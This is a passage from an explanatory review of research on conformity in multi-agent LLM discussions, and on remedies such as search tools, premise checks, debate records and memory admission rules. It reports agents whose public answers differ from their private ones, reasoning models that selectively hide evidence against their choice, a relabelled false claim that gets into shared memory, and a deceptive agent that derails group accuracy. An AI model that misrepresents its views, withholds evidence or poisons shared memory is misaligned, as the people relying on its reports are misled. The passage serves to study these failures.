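Each agent in the model has a private belief and makes a public statement, each of which is either right or wrong. The model does not represent the reasons in a message. In each round, an agent looks at the latest statements of several others and notes which answer most of them gave.

1. If that majority agrees with the agent's belief, the agent states its belief.
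2. If the majority disagrees, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the *withholding rate*. Otherwise it states its own belief.
3. An agent that has withheld adopts the majority's answer as its own belief with probability a, the *internalisation rate*.
4. An agent that has stated its belief may reconsider it. The chance of this is ρ (a number between 0 and 1) times the share of visible statements that contradict the agent. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r and to the wrong one otherwise.

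Reconsidering can therefore mislead as well as correct. When everyone an agent can see disagrees with it, a wrong belief becomes right with probability ρr, and a right belief becomes wrong with probability ρ(1 − r). The difference between the two is the *net correction rate*:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

It is positive only if r is above one half. At one half, dissent pushes beliefs equally in both directions, much as in the martingale model described earlier.

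Suppose only 10 agents in a group of 1,000 are right at first. We can check whether their number grows when a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, so γ = 0.6, and the withholding rate is 0.3.

- Three of the 10 withhold, and half of those adopt the wrong answer, a loss of 1.5.
- The other seven state their belief. Everything they see contradicts them, so they all reconsider, and a fifth of them end up wrong, a loss of 1.4.
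- Their seven statements also reach agents that are wrong. If each agent sees five others, about five agents see any one statement, and each has a one-in-five chance of reconsidering because of it. Each statement thus prompts one reconsideration on average, and 80% of these succeed, a gain of 5.6.

The 10 right agents become 12.7. For any values, the same bookkeeping multiplies the right minority by

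Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

where ca is the loss to internalisation and (1 − c)γ is the net gain from voiced dissent. The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which requires (1 − c)γ to be larger than ca. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

In the example, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3, Λ is 1.27 and the minority grows. At a rate of 0.7, Λ is 0.83, so the number of right agents falls from 10 to 8.3 and eventually to zero.

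Λ shows whether the minority grows or shrinks, but it isn't the exact growth per round. Agents react to statements that reflect beliefs from a round earlier, and the calculation above leaves out this delay. Including it doesn't change the threshold, but the minority then grows by about 18% a round in the first case and shrinks by about 13% in the second.

If agents never internalise what they say (a = 0), c* is 1, and withholding on its own can't trap the group, because agents keep their private beliefs and some of them speak in each round. The threshold also disappears if each agent sees only one other, because a single right statement is then the whole visible majority. Above the threshold, a group still ends up right if it starts with enough right agents, and otherwise stays wrong.

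### When no agent holds the truth

The example began with 10 right agents. If it had begun with none, multiplying by Λ would still give none. A wrong agent in this model reconsiders only when it sees a right statement, and no right statement appears if every agent believes and states the error. Reducing the withholding rate to zero would not help, because no agent has an objection to withhold.

A shared false premise is this case if all the agents really accept it. But the definition used here also covers agents that work from the premise without accepting it. An agent that writes about how lemons cure cancer, but would reject the claim if asked privately, counts as having a correct belief and making a false statement. A group with several such agents has objections that could be voiced, so its withholding rate matters a great deal.

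Mansuri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two answers, in which a clash between two *wrong* answers can make agents reconsider and reach the right one with probability r. Taken literally, this means the lemon group could correct its error if some agents argued for the alkalinity theory and others for the acidity theory. That depends entirely on r. Arman's Gemini agents disputed one another's mechanisms but kept the premise, which gives little reason to think that r is high.

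### Tests on groups that hold the evidence in pieces

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden profiles, the tasks described earlier in which each member holds part of the evidence. In the main task, five copies of a language model form a hiring panel that chooses between two candidates. All five read a briefing with three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most agents also have private notes with one point for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they see four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. An "informed" agent has four private points for the stronger candidate instead of two, so it sees five points for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker.

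Between zero and three of the five agents are informed, and the pooled evidence always favours the stronger candidate. Over three rounds, each agent publishes a recommendation and may reveal one of its notes. In each round, every agent also answers a separate query, and the other agents do not see this private answer.

The researchers ran nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three conditions. In the first, they told agents to answer honestly even if they contradicted everyone else. In the second, they told agents that the team valued agreement and that their evaluation would depend partly on cohesion. In the third, they gave neither instruction. Agents withheld objections more often as the pressure to conform increased. The gain from discussion (the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the first vote) fell as a group's withholding rate rose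 relative to its own estimated threshold. The settings kept the same order when the researchers measured withholding rates on half of the tasks and the gain on the other half.

A further test fixed the rate of withholding (c) in four models to check whether withholding causes the loss. When the program replaced each public answer with the visible majority's answer (c = 1), the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When it used each agent's private answer instead (c = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models, private and public answers already matched, so publishing the private ones revealed almost nothing new. An instruction to speak up would presumably also reveal little in such models.

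The task affected withholding about as much as the instruction did. Withholding was lowest on a benchmark where each private clue rules out one option, and highest on a medical benchmark where most private clues are neutral and even the decisive one is weak. Agents seem to speak up more readily when they have a definite reason, which a general instruction to dissent doesn't give them.

The measured withholding rate counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately preferring another answer in the *previous* round. It therefore includes agents that the majority has persuaded in the meantime, who are also counted as internalising. Most of the reasoning models' "withheld" rounds were of this kind. The agent's private answer had already changed, and the available evidence usually favoured the majority. Only GPT-4o-mini and groups told to value cohesion often gave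 public answers that differed from their private ones.

The estimates of γ need similar care because they measure how private answers moved while dissent was visible, which isn't the same as the effect of dissent. GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw any disagreement, like the agents in Hao and colleagues' reflection control that changed their answers when simply asked again. The estimates of r were also close to one, probably because these tasks contain evidence that points to the right answer.

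Finally, groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicted. The extra recoveries came when private notes reached the shared discussion, which the model doesn't account for. On a set of multi-step factual questions, the estimated net correction was negative in every setting, so the model predicted no recovery, yet discussion still helped a little.

### Why speaking up may not be enough

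In the model, an honesty instruction lowers c, but the group recovers only if c falls below c*, which depends on how agents treat what they hear. For a group with the earlier values, a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.55. For a group that internalises much more and corrects much less, with a = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, c* is 0.10. An instruction that cuts withholding from 70% to 30% lets the first group recover. In the second, Λ is still only 0.80, and the correct minority dies out even though most of its members speak.

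Reasoning models resembled the second group. They withheld less than the others yet stayed above their thresholds under all three conditions, because their private answers tended to move to the majority along with their public ones. The researchers then switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest level in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Withholding didn't change consistently. Internalisation fell or stayed the same, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models.

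Reasoning models also shared evidence selectively, revealing notes that supported their own choice and withholding notes that counted against it. GPT-4o-mini more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion.

This result can be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did better in debate than in private revision, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues tested whether peers help a reasoning model on exam questions, while Mansuri and colleagues tested whether the same model gains more from discussion with reasoning on or off when the evidence is split. Reasoning could improve an agent's own answers and still make it less useful to a group.

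### How far apart are private and public answers?

Agents' public and private answers differ much more often when the agents have something to lose by disagreeing openly. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents discuss a workplace promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record one that its partner would never see. With no added pressure, the two answers from the agent under study differed about 3% of the time. They differed about 40% of the time when the prompt gave that agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, for example because it depended on its partner's support.

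The ten models varied widely. When the pressure against dissent came from the agents' shared history, public and off-the-record answers differed in 9.3% of turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some off-the-record answers, agents gave career risk or an obligation to a sponsor as their reason for going along in public, although no prompt had told them to agree. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat these answers as an agent's real beliefs, because "off the record" is another framing that can change what a model writes. Dissent carries no career risk in an ordinary debate about lemons, so the rate at which public and off-the-record answers differ there may be closer to the 3%.

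An agent told to hold a view may still not defend it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) ran 100 discussions of a policy or norm, such as a return to the office, with 20 agents in each. The prompts gave 16 of the 20 reasons to oppose it privately, but also told them that others seemed supportive and that they should try to fit in. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of these opponents spoke neutrally or in favour. Without the cues about others' support and fitting in, the range was still 52% to 92%.

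After two rounds, the program added a message from someone who had "serious concerns" and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Four in five agents had a reason to agree, but in seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of discussions. For GPT-4o, the figure was 48%. A different message, which claimed that several people had privately shared the concerns, produced a rise that large in 64% of discussions for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3.3 70B (up from 9%), but in none for Kimi-K2.7. The discussions were about matters of opinion, and YS scored the messages by keywords, a method that matched human readers' judgments 82% of the time.

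Majority pressure still affects the newest models, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. They repeated each question 100 times, with and without a note saying that the other participants had all chosen a particular word.

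With ten such participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often than without them if they already used that word fairly often. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never produced but which was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. If the same holds for premises, a group could move an agent from one theory of the lemon cure to another far more easily than from accepting the cure to rejecting it.

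Much of what looks like deference to a group may also be a response to repeated text rather than to other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small models a question, inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially right answers when the lines had no speaker, 57.4% when the lines were attributed to numbered persons, and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of experts. After a plain request to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3%.

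### Agents that misjudge what the others think

An agent deciding whether to speak may also underestimate how many others share its doubt. After the discussion, YS asked agents from three models what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true share was 80%, but the average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately reject something but go along with it because each believes the others accept it.

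In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in decisions that have a right answer. They wrote 480 scenarios in which four agents must each approve a case, block it or send it for further review. In one, a bank is reviewing a $5 million transfer that passes through newly created anonymous wallets. The client has complete paperwork but gives a vague explanation, so the right decision is further review.

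Each agent first decided alone. It then read comments, scripted by the researchers and attributed to the other agents, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating one. In the bank case, the comments pointed out that the client had supplied every required document and that unusual patterns are normal in the client's business. The agent then made a public decision and guessed the others' private decisions. In another condition, it saw the others' actual private decisions. The table shows results for five of the nine models.

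| Model | Right alone | Right after the hints | Right after seeing the others' private decisions | Wrong guess about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 55.6% |

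Accuracy fell in all nine models. In 47.3% of scenarios with Qwen2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents answered correctly alone but at most one did so publicly. Neutral comments did much less harm, and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 72.8% of the time after reading them.

The wrong guesses don't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the prompt told agents to estimate the others' views only from the comments, which the researchers had written to suggest a view that most agents didn't hold. A careful reader would often have guessed wrong too. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also say they haven't shown that the wrong guesses cause the bad decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed wrong most often but lost only 16 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B guessed wrong least often and lost 48. The comments also contain arguments, which may have persuaded some agents on their merits.

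Revealing the private decisions repaired most of the damage in most models, but those decisions were right about three-quarters of the time, so each agent could also infer from them what the answer probably was. If every member of a group privately accepted a false premise, the same disclosure would show unanimous support for it. Collecting private answers before a discussion can therefore reveal hidden disagreement, but it can't expose an error that all the agents privately share.

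### What remains inside an agent that gives in

A private answer is still something a model writes in response to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked instead at models' internal activity at the moment when an agent repeats a majority's wrong answer. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The intermediate step, Spain, is called the *bridge*, and it appears nowhere in the discussion. (Ni and Zou also call it a "premise", in the sense of a step in the agent's own reasoning, and not a claim that the whole group takes as given.)

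In Ni and Zou's illustration, an agent first completes the statement alone and answers Madrid. Three scripted peers then all claim the answer is Rome. Just before the agent answers again, the researchers check whether "Spain" is still active inside the model. They tested only questions that the agent had first answered correctly, about facts the model demonstrably knew. Those facts made up between 3% and 9% of the collection they drew on.

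Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. In one example, a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows the pattern for "spider" inside the model before it answers "8", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6".

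Ni and Zou measured how much more often the lens ranked the original bridge among its top 100 words than it did an unrelated bridge, such as another country. A score of 0 means the original bridge appeared no more often than the unrelated one, and 1 is the maximum. The scores in the table cover only agents that gave in. In the control condition, the program replaced the agent's own first answer with the words "answer submitted", so the agent could no longer read it.

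| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Trace of the bridge | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that gave in still clearly represented their original bridge. Nearly all of these agents had given in on questions about people's birthplaces or universities, since in three of the four models no agent gave in on a capital city. When a control hid the agent's own earlier answer, a trace of the original bridge appeared in all four models. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent was inferring the bridge from that answer, so a model can work out the bridge from the question while giving the majority's answer.

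The control also had a large effect on conformity. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Seeing the earlier answer also made the other Qwen model and Gemma give in less often, though the effect was weaker, while Llama gave in more often. The agent's first answer was correct in this test, so seeing it helped preserve a correct answer rather than an error.

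How the peers argued also affected how often they persuaded agents. Peers who gave the wrong answer and also asserted a wrong bridge (the intermediate claim, "the country is Italy" in the illustration) persuaded agents about as often as, or more often than, peers who gave only the wrong answer. The rates were 49% against 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 52% against 25% for Gemma. Peers who conceded the right bridge but gave a wrong final answer persuaded agents least often, between 0% and 24% of the time.

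In the Qwen models, some agents that had given in could still be brought back to the right answer by amplifying the remaining trace of the bridge. When the researchers did this in Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely next word in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B (19% against 9%), and the method had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

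Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a premise without believing it. The trace shows that the model computes a step towards the right answer, but not that it accepts that answer or objects to the majority's. Nor does a missing trace show that an agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer whatever they believed, the trace fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, though the order gave them no reason to change their view. The experiments were also narrow, with scripted peers that repeated one sentence word for word and bridges that were all countries, cities or universities.

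Reading these traces didn't provide a better way to settle a debate either. In free debates among three copies of a model, the researchers counted the answer that the lens ranked highest inside each agent as that agent's vote. In the first round after the initial answers, this method was less accurate than voting on the stated answers for all four models (71% against 76% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). It was more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated answers had got worse for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

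These agents all knew the right answer before their peers spoke, which makes them quite unlike agents that start from a shared false premise. In a closer case, Davide and Collova (2026), cited by Ni and Zou, found that a model that goes along with a false presupposition can still represent the true entity internally. They tested a single model answering alone, but the result suggests that some agents in a group like the lemon discussion may have the information needed to object without ever writing an objection.

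## Where can the correction come from when no agent holds it?

An instruction to dissent can only bring out information that some agent already has. A working group has no program that announces the truth, unlike Arman's groups, so any correction its members lack has to come from documents, a separate check of the premise, or a record of earlier debates.

### A true statement next to the false one

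The simplest remedy is to put a true statement where the agents will read it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a *shared memory*, a store of claims that several agents read and add to. In each run, six agents spent six rounds reading source documents, looking up earlier entries and proposing new ones, and a rule determined which proposals were admitted. Another copy of the same model then answered a question using only the store. The researchers invented all the content, so no model could have learned the answer in training.

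The tests covered Claude Opus 5 and three small open models. In the 1,551 cases where the agents had added nothing to the store, the answering model always declined to answer. The table shows how often it gave only the false value when the store held false entries.

| False entries in the store | No true entry | With a true entry |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% of 553 cases | 15% of 160 cases |
| Two | 95% of 22 cases | 0% of 8 cases |
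| Three or more | 89% of 57 cases | 42% of 24 cases |

A single true entry therefore made a large difference, but the 15% understates the remaining error because it excludes another 46 of the 160 cases, in which the answer named both values. Including those, the falsehood appeared in about 44% of answers, ranging from 16% for Claude Opus 5 to 60% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The protection seems to weaken as false entries accumulate, as one would expect if each entry counts as a separate piece of evidence. But the trend rests on only 24 cases. Many of these probably came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose agents proposed about nine times as many false claims as the next model's, so the 42% may partly reflect that model. All the cases with both kinds of entry came from scenarios in which an authoritative source confirmed the truth two rounds after the conflict began, so an ordinary remark from a peer might protect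 less.

The agents' discussion added little new information, true or false. In one set of 60 runs, Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the store. The agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but total false entries fell only from 28 to 27. The falsehoods came mainly from the source documents, and reading the store mostly led agents to repeat or build on what was already there.

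### Evidence from outside

If agents only repeat what they have read, one solution is to give them something else to read. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives two debaters different search tools. One searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each has to decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the evidence. One example claim is about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in over his career.

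1. Each debater writes a search query based on the claim alone and receives the three closest documents. The early queries about Ott found only statistics for single seasons, which led to a verdict of "not enough info".
2. Each debater reads the other's answer and decides whether to change its own query. The rewritten query asked for "total career RBIs" (runs batted in).
3. The new search found the career total, 1,860, and the system reached the right verdict.
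4. After each round, a model scores how well each answer follows from its documents and how directly it addresses the claim. The debate ends early if the debaters agree and both answers score high enough. After three rounds without such an agreement, a judge model decides.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of 200 claims.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no documents | 47.0% | 58.4% |
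| One model that can search | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Debate, no documents | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate, documents retrieved once beforehand | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

Searching didn't help a model working alone, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or incomplete documents. Giving the debaters different sources helped most. With GPT-4o-mini, two debaters averaged about 63% when they used the same tool and 71% when they used different tools. Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points on any set of claims, well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Jeong and colleagues don't report costs, but in every round each debater must write a query, search and answer, and a model must score the result.

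The agents also knew from the start that they were checking a claim. An agent in the lemon discussion might instead look up how lemon juice affects the body's acidity and find accurate documents that don't mention whether lemons cure cancer. A search tool can correct a premise only if an agent searches for evidence about the premise itself.

Debate can also help agents use evidence they already have. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DebateCV, in which two debaters receive the same documents, one to support a claim and the other to refute it, and a moderator model decides. One claim stated that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted it because an amendment proposing such a duty had failed. The debater assigned to refute the claim quoted the law, which already contained the duty, and explained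 that the amendment had failed because it was redundant.

Here a devil's advocate corrected an error because the correction was in the documents. Better documents also improved accuracy more than debate did. With GPT-4o as the moderator, DebateCV judged 41.6% of claims correctly without evidence, 57.4% with documents found by automatic search and 75.8% with the documents human fact-checkers had used. A single GPT-4o scored 34.4%, 52.2% and 64.2% under the same three conditions.

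The gain from debate was smaller when He and colleagues compared models trained for the task. With automatically retrieved documents, DebateCV scored 72.0% and a single model scored 70.2%. The debate cost about 2.1 cents per claim, more than three times the 0.6 cents for a single untrained model. Assigned opposition also made false reports of conflicting evidence more common. Before training, a Llama moderator gave that verdict for 26.2% of the claims to which it didn't apply, compared with 12.6% for a single model. Perhaps even a clear case looks disputed when each side has an assigned debater. Training on about 3,000 claims with known verdicts reduced the rate to 1.5%.

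### Checking the premise before answering

A system can also check the premise before any agent builds on it. Usually, a model lists what the question takes for granted, checks each item, and then answers or corrects the question. For "How does eating only lemons cure cancer?", the list would include "eating only lemons cures cancer". If the check finds this false, the final prompt tells the model to correct it. In a group, the check could run in a separate prompt, without the shared history of messages that support the premise.

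Most questions are sound, and a poor checker will reject many of them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several methods on single models, using both sound questions and questions with false premises. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the reply clearly corrected a false premise or answered a sound question without challenging it.

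The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on questions about cancer when it had no outside documents. The averages follow from the published distribution of scores. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false premise, the share the researchers found in 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations.

| Method | False premise | Sound question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
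| List the assumptions, check them, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| First ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Listing and checking assumptions gains 1.11 points on each question with a false premise and loses 1.13 on each sound one, so it would improve the overall score only if at least about half of all questions had a false premise. Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall, but in this comparison the tuned prompt did just as well overall and was much better at correcting false premises. A program produced the tuned prompt by repeatedly rewriting it and keeping the versions that scored best on example questions, so this method requires examples of both sound questions and questions with false premises.

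Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step by giving models the correct list of assumptions. On the cancer questions, Gemini rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It did no better with web search, and with longer reasoning it accepted only 22% of the true ones. On simpler facts, such as who someone's parents were, it accepted 76% of the true assumptions with web search. At that rate, a sound question that rests on three assumptions would pass all three checks only 44% of the time, if the checks are independent. The researchers attribute the rejection of true assumptions to models' tendency to reject whatever they can't confirm.

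The 13% estimate comes from a small sample of general questions, and the share may well be higher in medicine or law, where people often ask about things they don't understand. Checking is also more worthwhile when someone already has a reason to doubt the premise. Checking every discussion would lead agents to "correct" many true claims.

### A record of earlier debates

A system can also store corrections from earlier debates. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called R²-MAD that does this. The researchers run debates on practice questions with known answers. For each round after the first answers, they record what each agent wrote, how many agents agreed, the right answer and whether that agent ended up right. In a new debate, each agent receives a few recorded rounds that resemble the current one.

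The choice of records depends on how much the agents agree. The program uses a weight

λ = 1 − 0.9 × (share of agents that give the most popular answer)

to balance two aims. It gives weight λ to records that resemble the current debate and ended well, and weight 1 − λ to variety among the records. If three agents give three different answers, λ is 0.7, so the program mostly chooses similar debates that succeeded. If all three agree, λ is 0.1 and variety matters most. This makes room for records in which a similar majority turned out to be wrong.

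R²-MAD also labels each peer's message as high or low confidence, based on how often similar messages from that peer were right in the chosen records. Jin and colleagues extend Estornell and Liu's formula to describe both parts. The records change the agent's starting odds, and the confidence labels raise each message's effect to a power w, which is below 1 for low-confidence messages.

In the earlier lemon example, an agent started at odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the cure, and five explanations, each doubling the odds, took it to 48 to 1. If w is 0.5 for every message, the five explanations multiply the odds by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, and the agent ends at 8.5 to 1. Even if w were 0, the agent would only return to 3 to 2. Trusting peers less can't correct an agent that was already wrong before it read their messages. The correction would have to come from the records, which, with w at 0.5, would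 need to favour the truth by more than 8.5 to 1.

The best results came from Qwen2.5-7B. On economics questions where the first majority was wrong, R²-MAD ended with the right answer 29.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for ordinary debate. On engineering questions, the figures were 27.1% and 17.4%. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, none of the three debate methods tested reached 10% on the economics questions. Jin and colleagues suggest that the misconceptions a strong model does hold are especially hard to correct.

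Jin and colleagues call a wrong first majority a "shared misconception", but in a group of three, one agent may still have been right. They don't report separate results for groups in which every agent began wrong. In principle, R²-MAD can help such groups, because the records include right answers that no current agent has given. Some of the benefit may come from the records rather than the debate. On TruthfulQA, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B given records from the same collection matched R²-MAD at 72.3%, though single agents did worse than R²-MAD in the other three comparisons.

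R²-MAD takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary debate and needs practice questions with known outcomes. In these tests, the practice questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the records were probably more relevant than they would be in ordinary use. The records could help the lemon group if they included an earlier debate about a miracle diet, but Jin and colleagues warn that records of mistaken debates could reinforce an error.

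### Clues in the way agents argue

Another approach is to look for signs in the debate itself that the majority is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final vote was two to one in 686 debates, and the dissenter was right in 175 of these, about one in four.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such cases. The classifier is a set of decision trees, not a language model, and uses 22 features of each debate. Some features describe behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments. Others are GPT-4o's ratings of each side's reasoning, made without seeing the right answer. When the classifier gives the minority a high enough probability of being right, the system replaces the majority's answer with the minority's.

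These replacements were right 81.2% of the time, and they improved accuracy on all six sets of questions. A language model that read the same debates and chose a side made accuracy worse. However, He and colleagues chose the classifier threshold that produced the largest gain on each set, so the results probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new questions. The system also needs past debates with known answers for training, and a GPT-4o review of each split debate.

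Minority Sentinel never changes a unanimous answer, so it can't correct an error that all the agents still share at the end. A warning that a unanimous answer looked unreliable could prompt a search or a human review, but it wouldn't provide a better answer. The researchers report that majority voting was right on 74.3% of the questions and that always choosing correctly between the majority and minority answers would have raised this to 84.3%, so no classifier that only chooses between the two could correct the remaining 15.7%.

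If every agent starts with a wrong answer but one finds the right answer during the debate, Minority Sentinel could help by recognising that the new minority is right. *When Debate Helps* (2026) considers debate as a source of new candidate answers. Hao and colleagues' artificial discussions suggest that agents rarely find the right answer this way. If the premise is false, the new answer may also be another theory of how lemons cure cancer, and Minority Sentinel would then have to choose between two answers that both accept the premise.

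### New information can also be false

Most of these methods depend on agents accepting information from outside the group, which can also let in false information. Li and colleagues tested several rules for what to admit to the shared memory. One rule admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from sources labelled as authoritative. With this rule, the answering model gave false answers in 6% to 9% of runs, depending on which model was used, compared with 32% to 47% when the memory accepted everything.

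But the rule depended entirely on the label. When the researchers reworded a false claim and labelled the copy as an official register, the answering model repeated it in 70% of cases. The rule also kept out more than half of the true claims.

Requiring support from two independent sources worked poorly too. Simple versions of this rule admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, but 12% to 33% of false ones. Another version was given exact information about which sources had copied from others. It blocked every copied falsehood, but when two independent sources made the same false claim, it admitted the claim 95% of the time. None of the rules removed entries from the memory, so the 1,695 false claims they admitted were never corrected.

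A dishonest agent can exploit the same openness. In the object-tracking task from *When Truth Is Distributed*, 72.5% of groups reached a true majority without a deceptive agent, but only 14.2% did with one.
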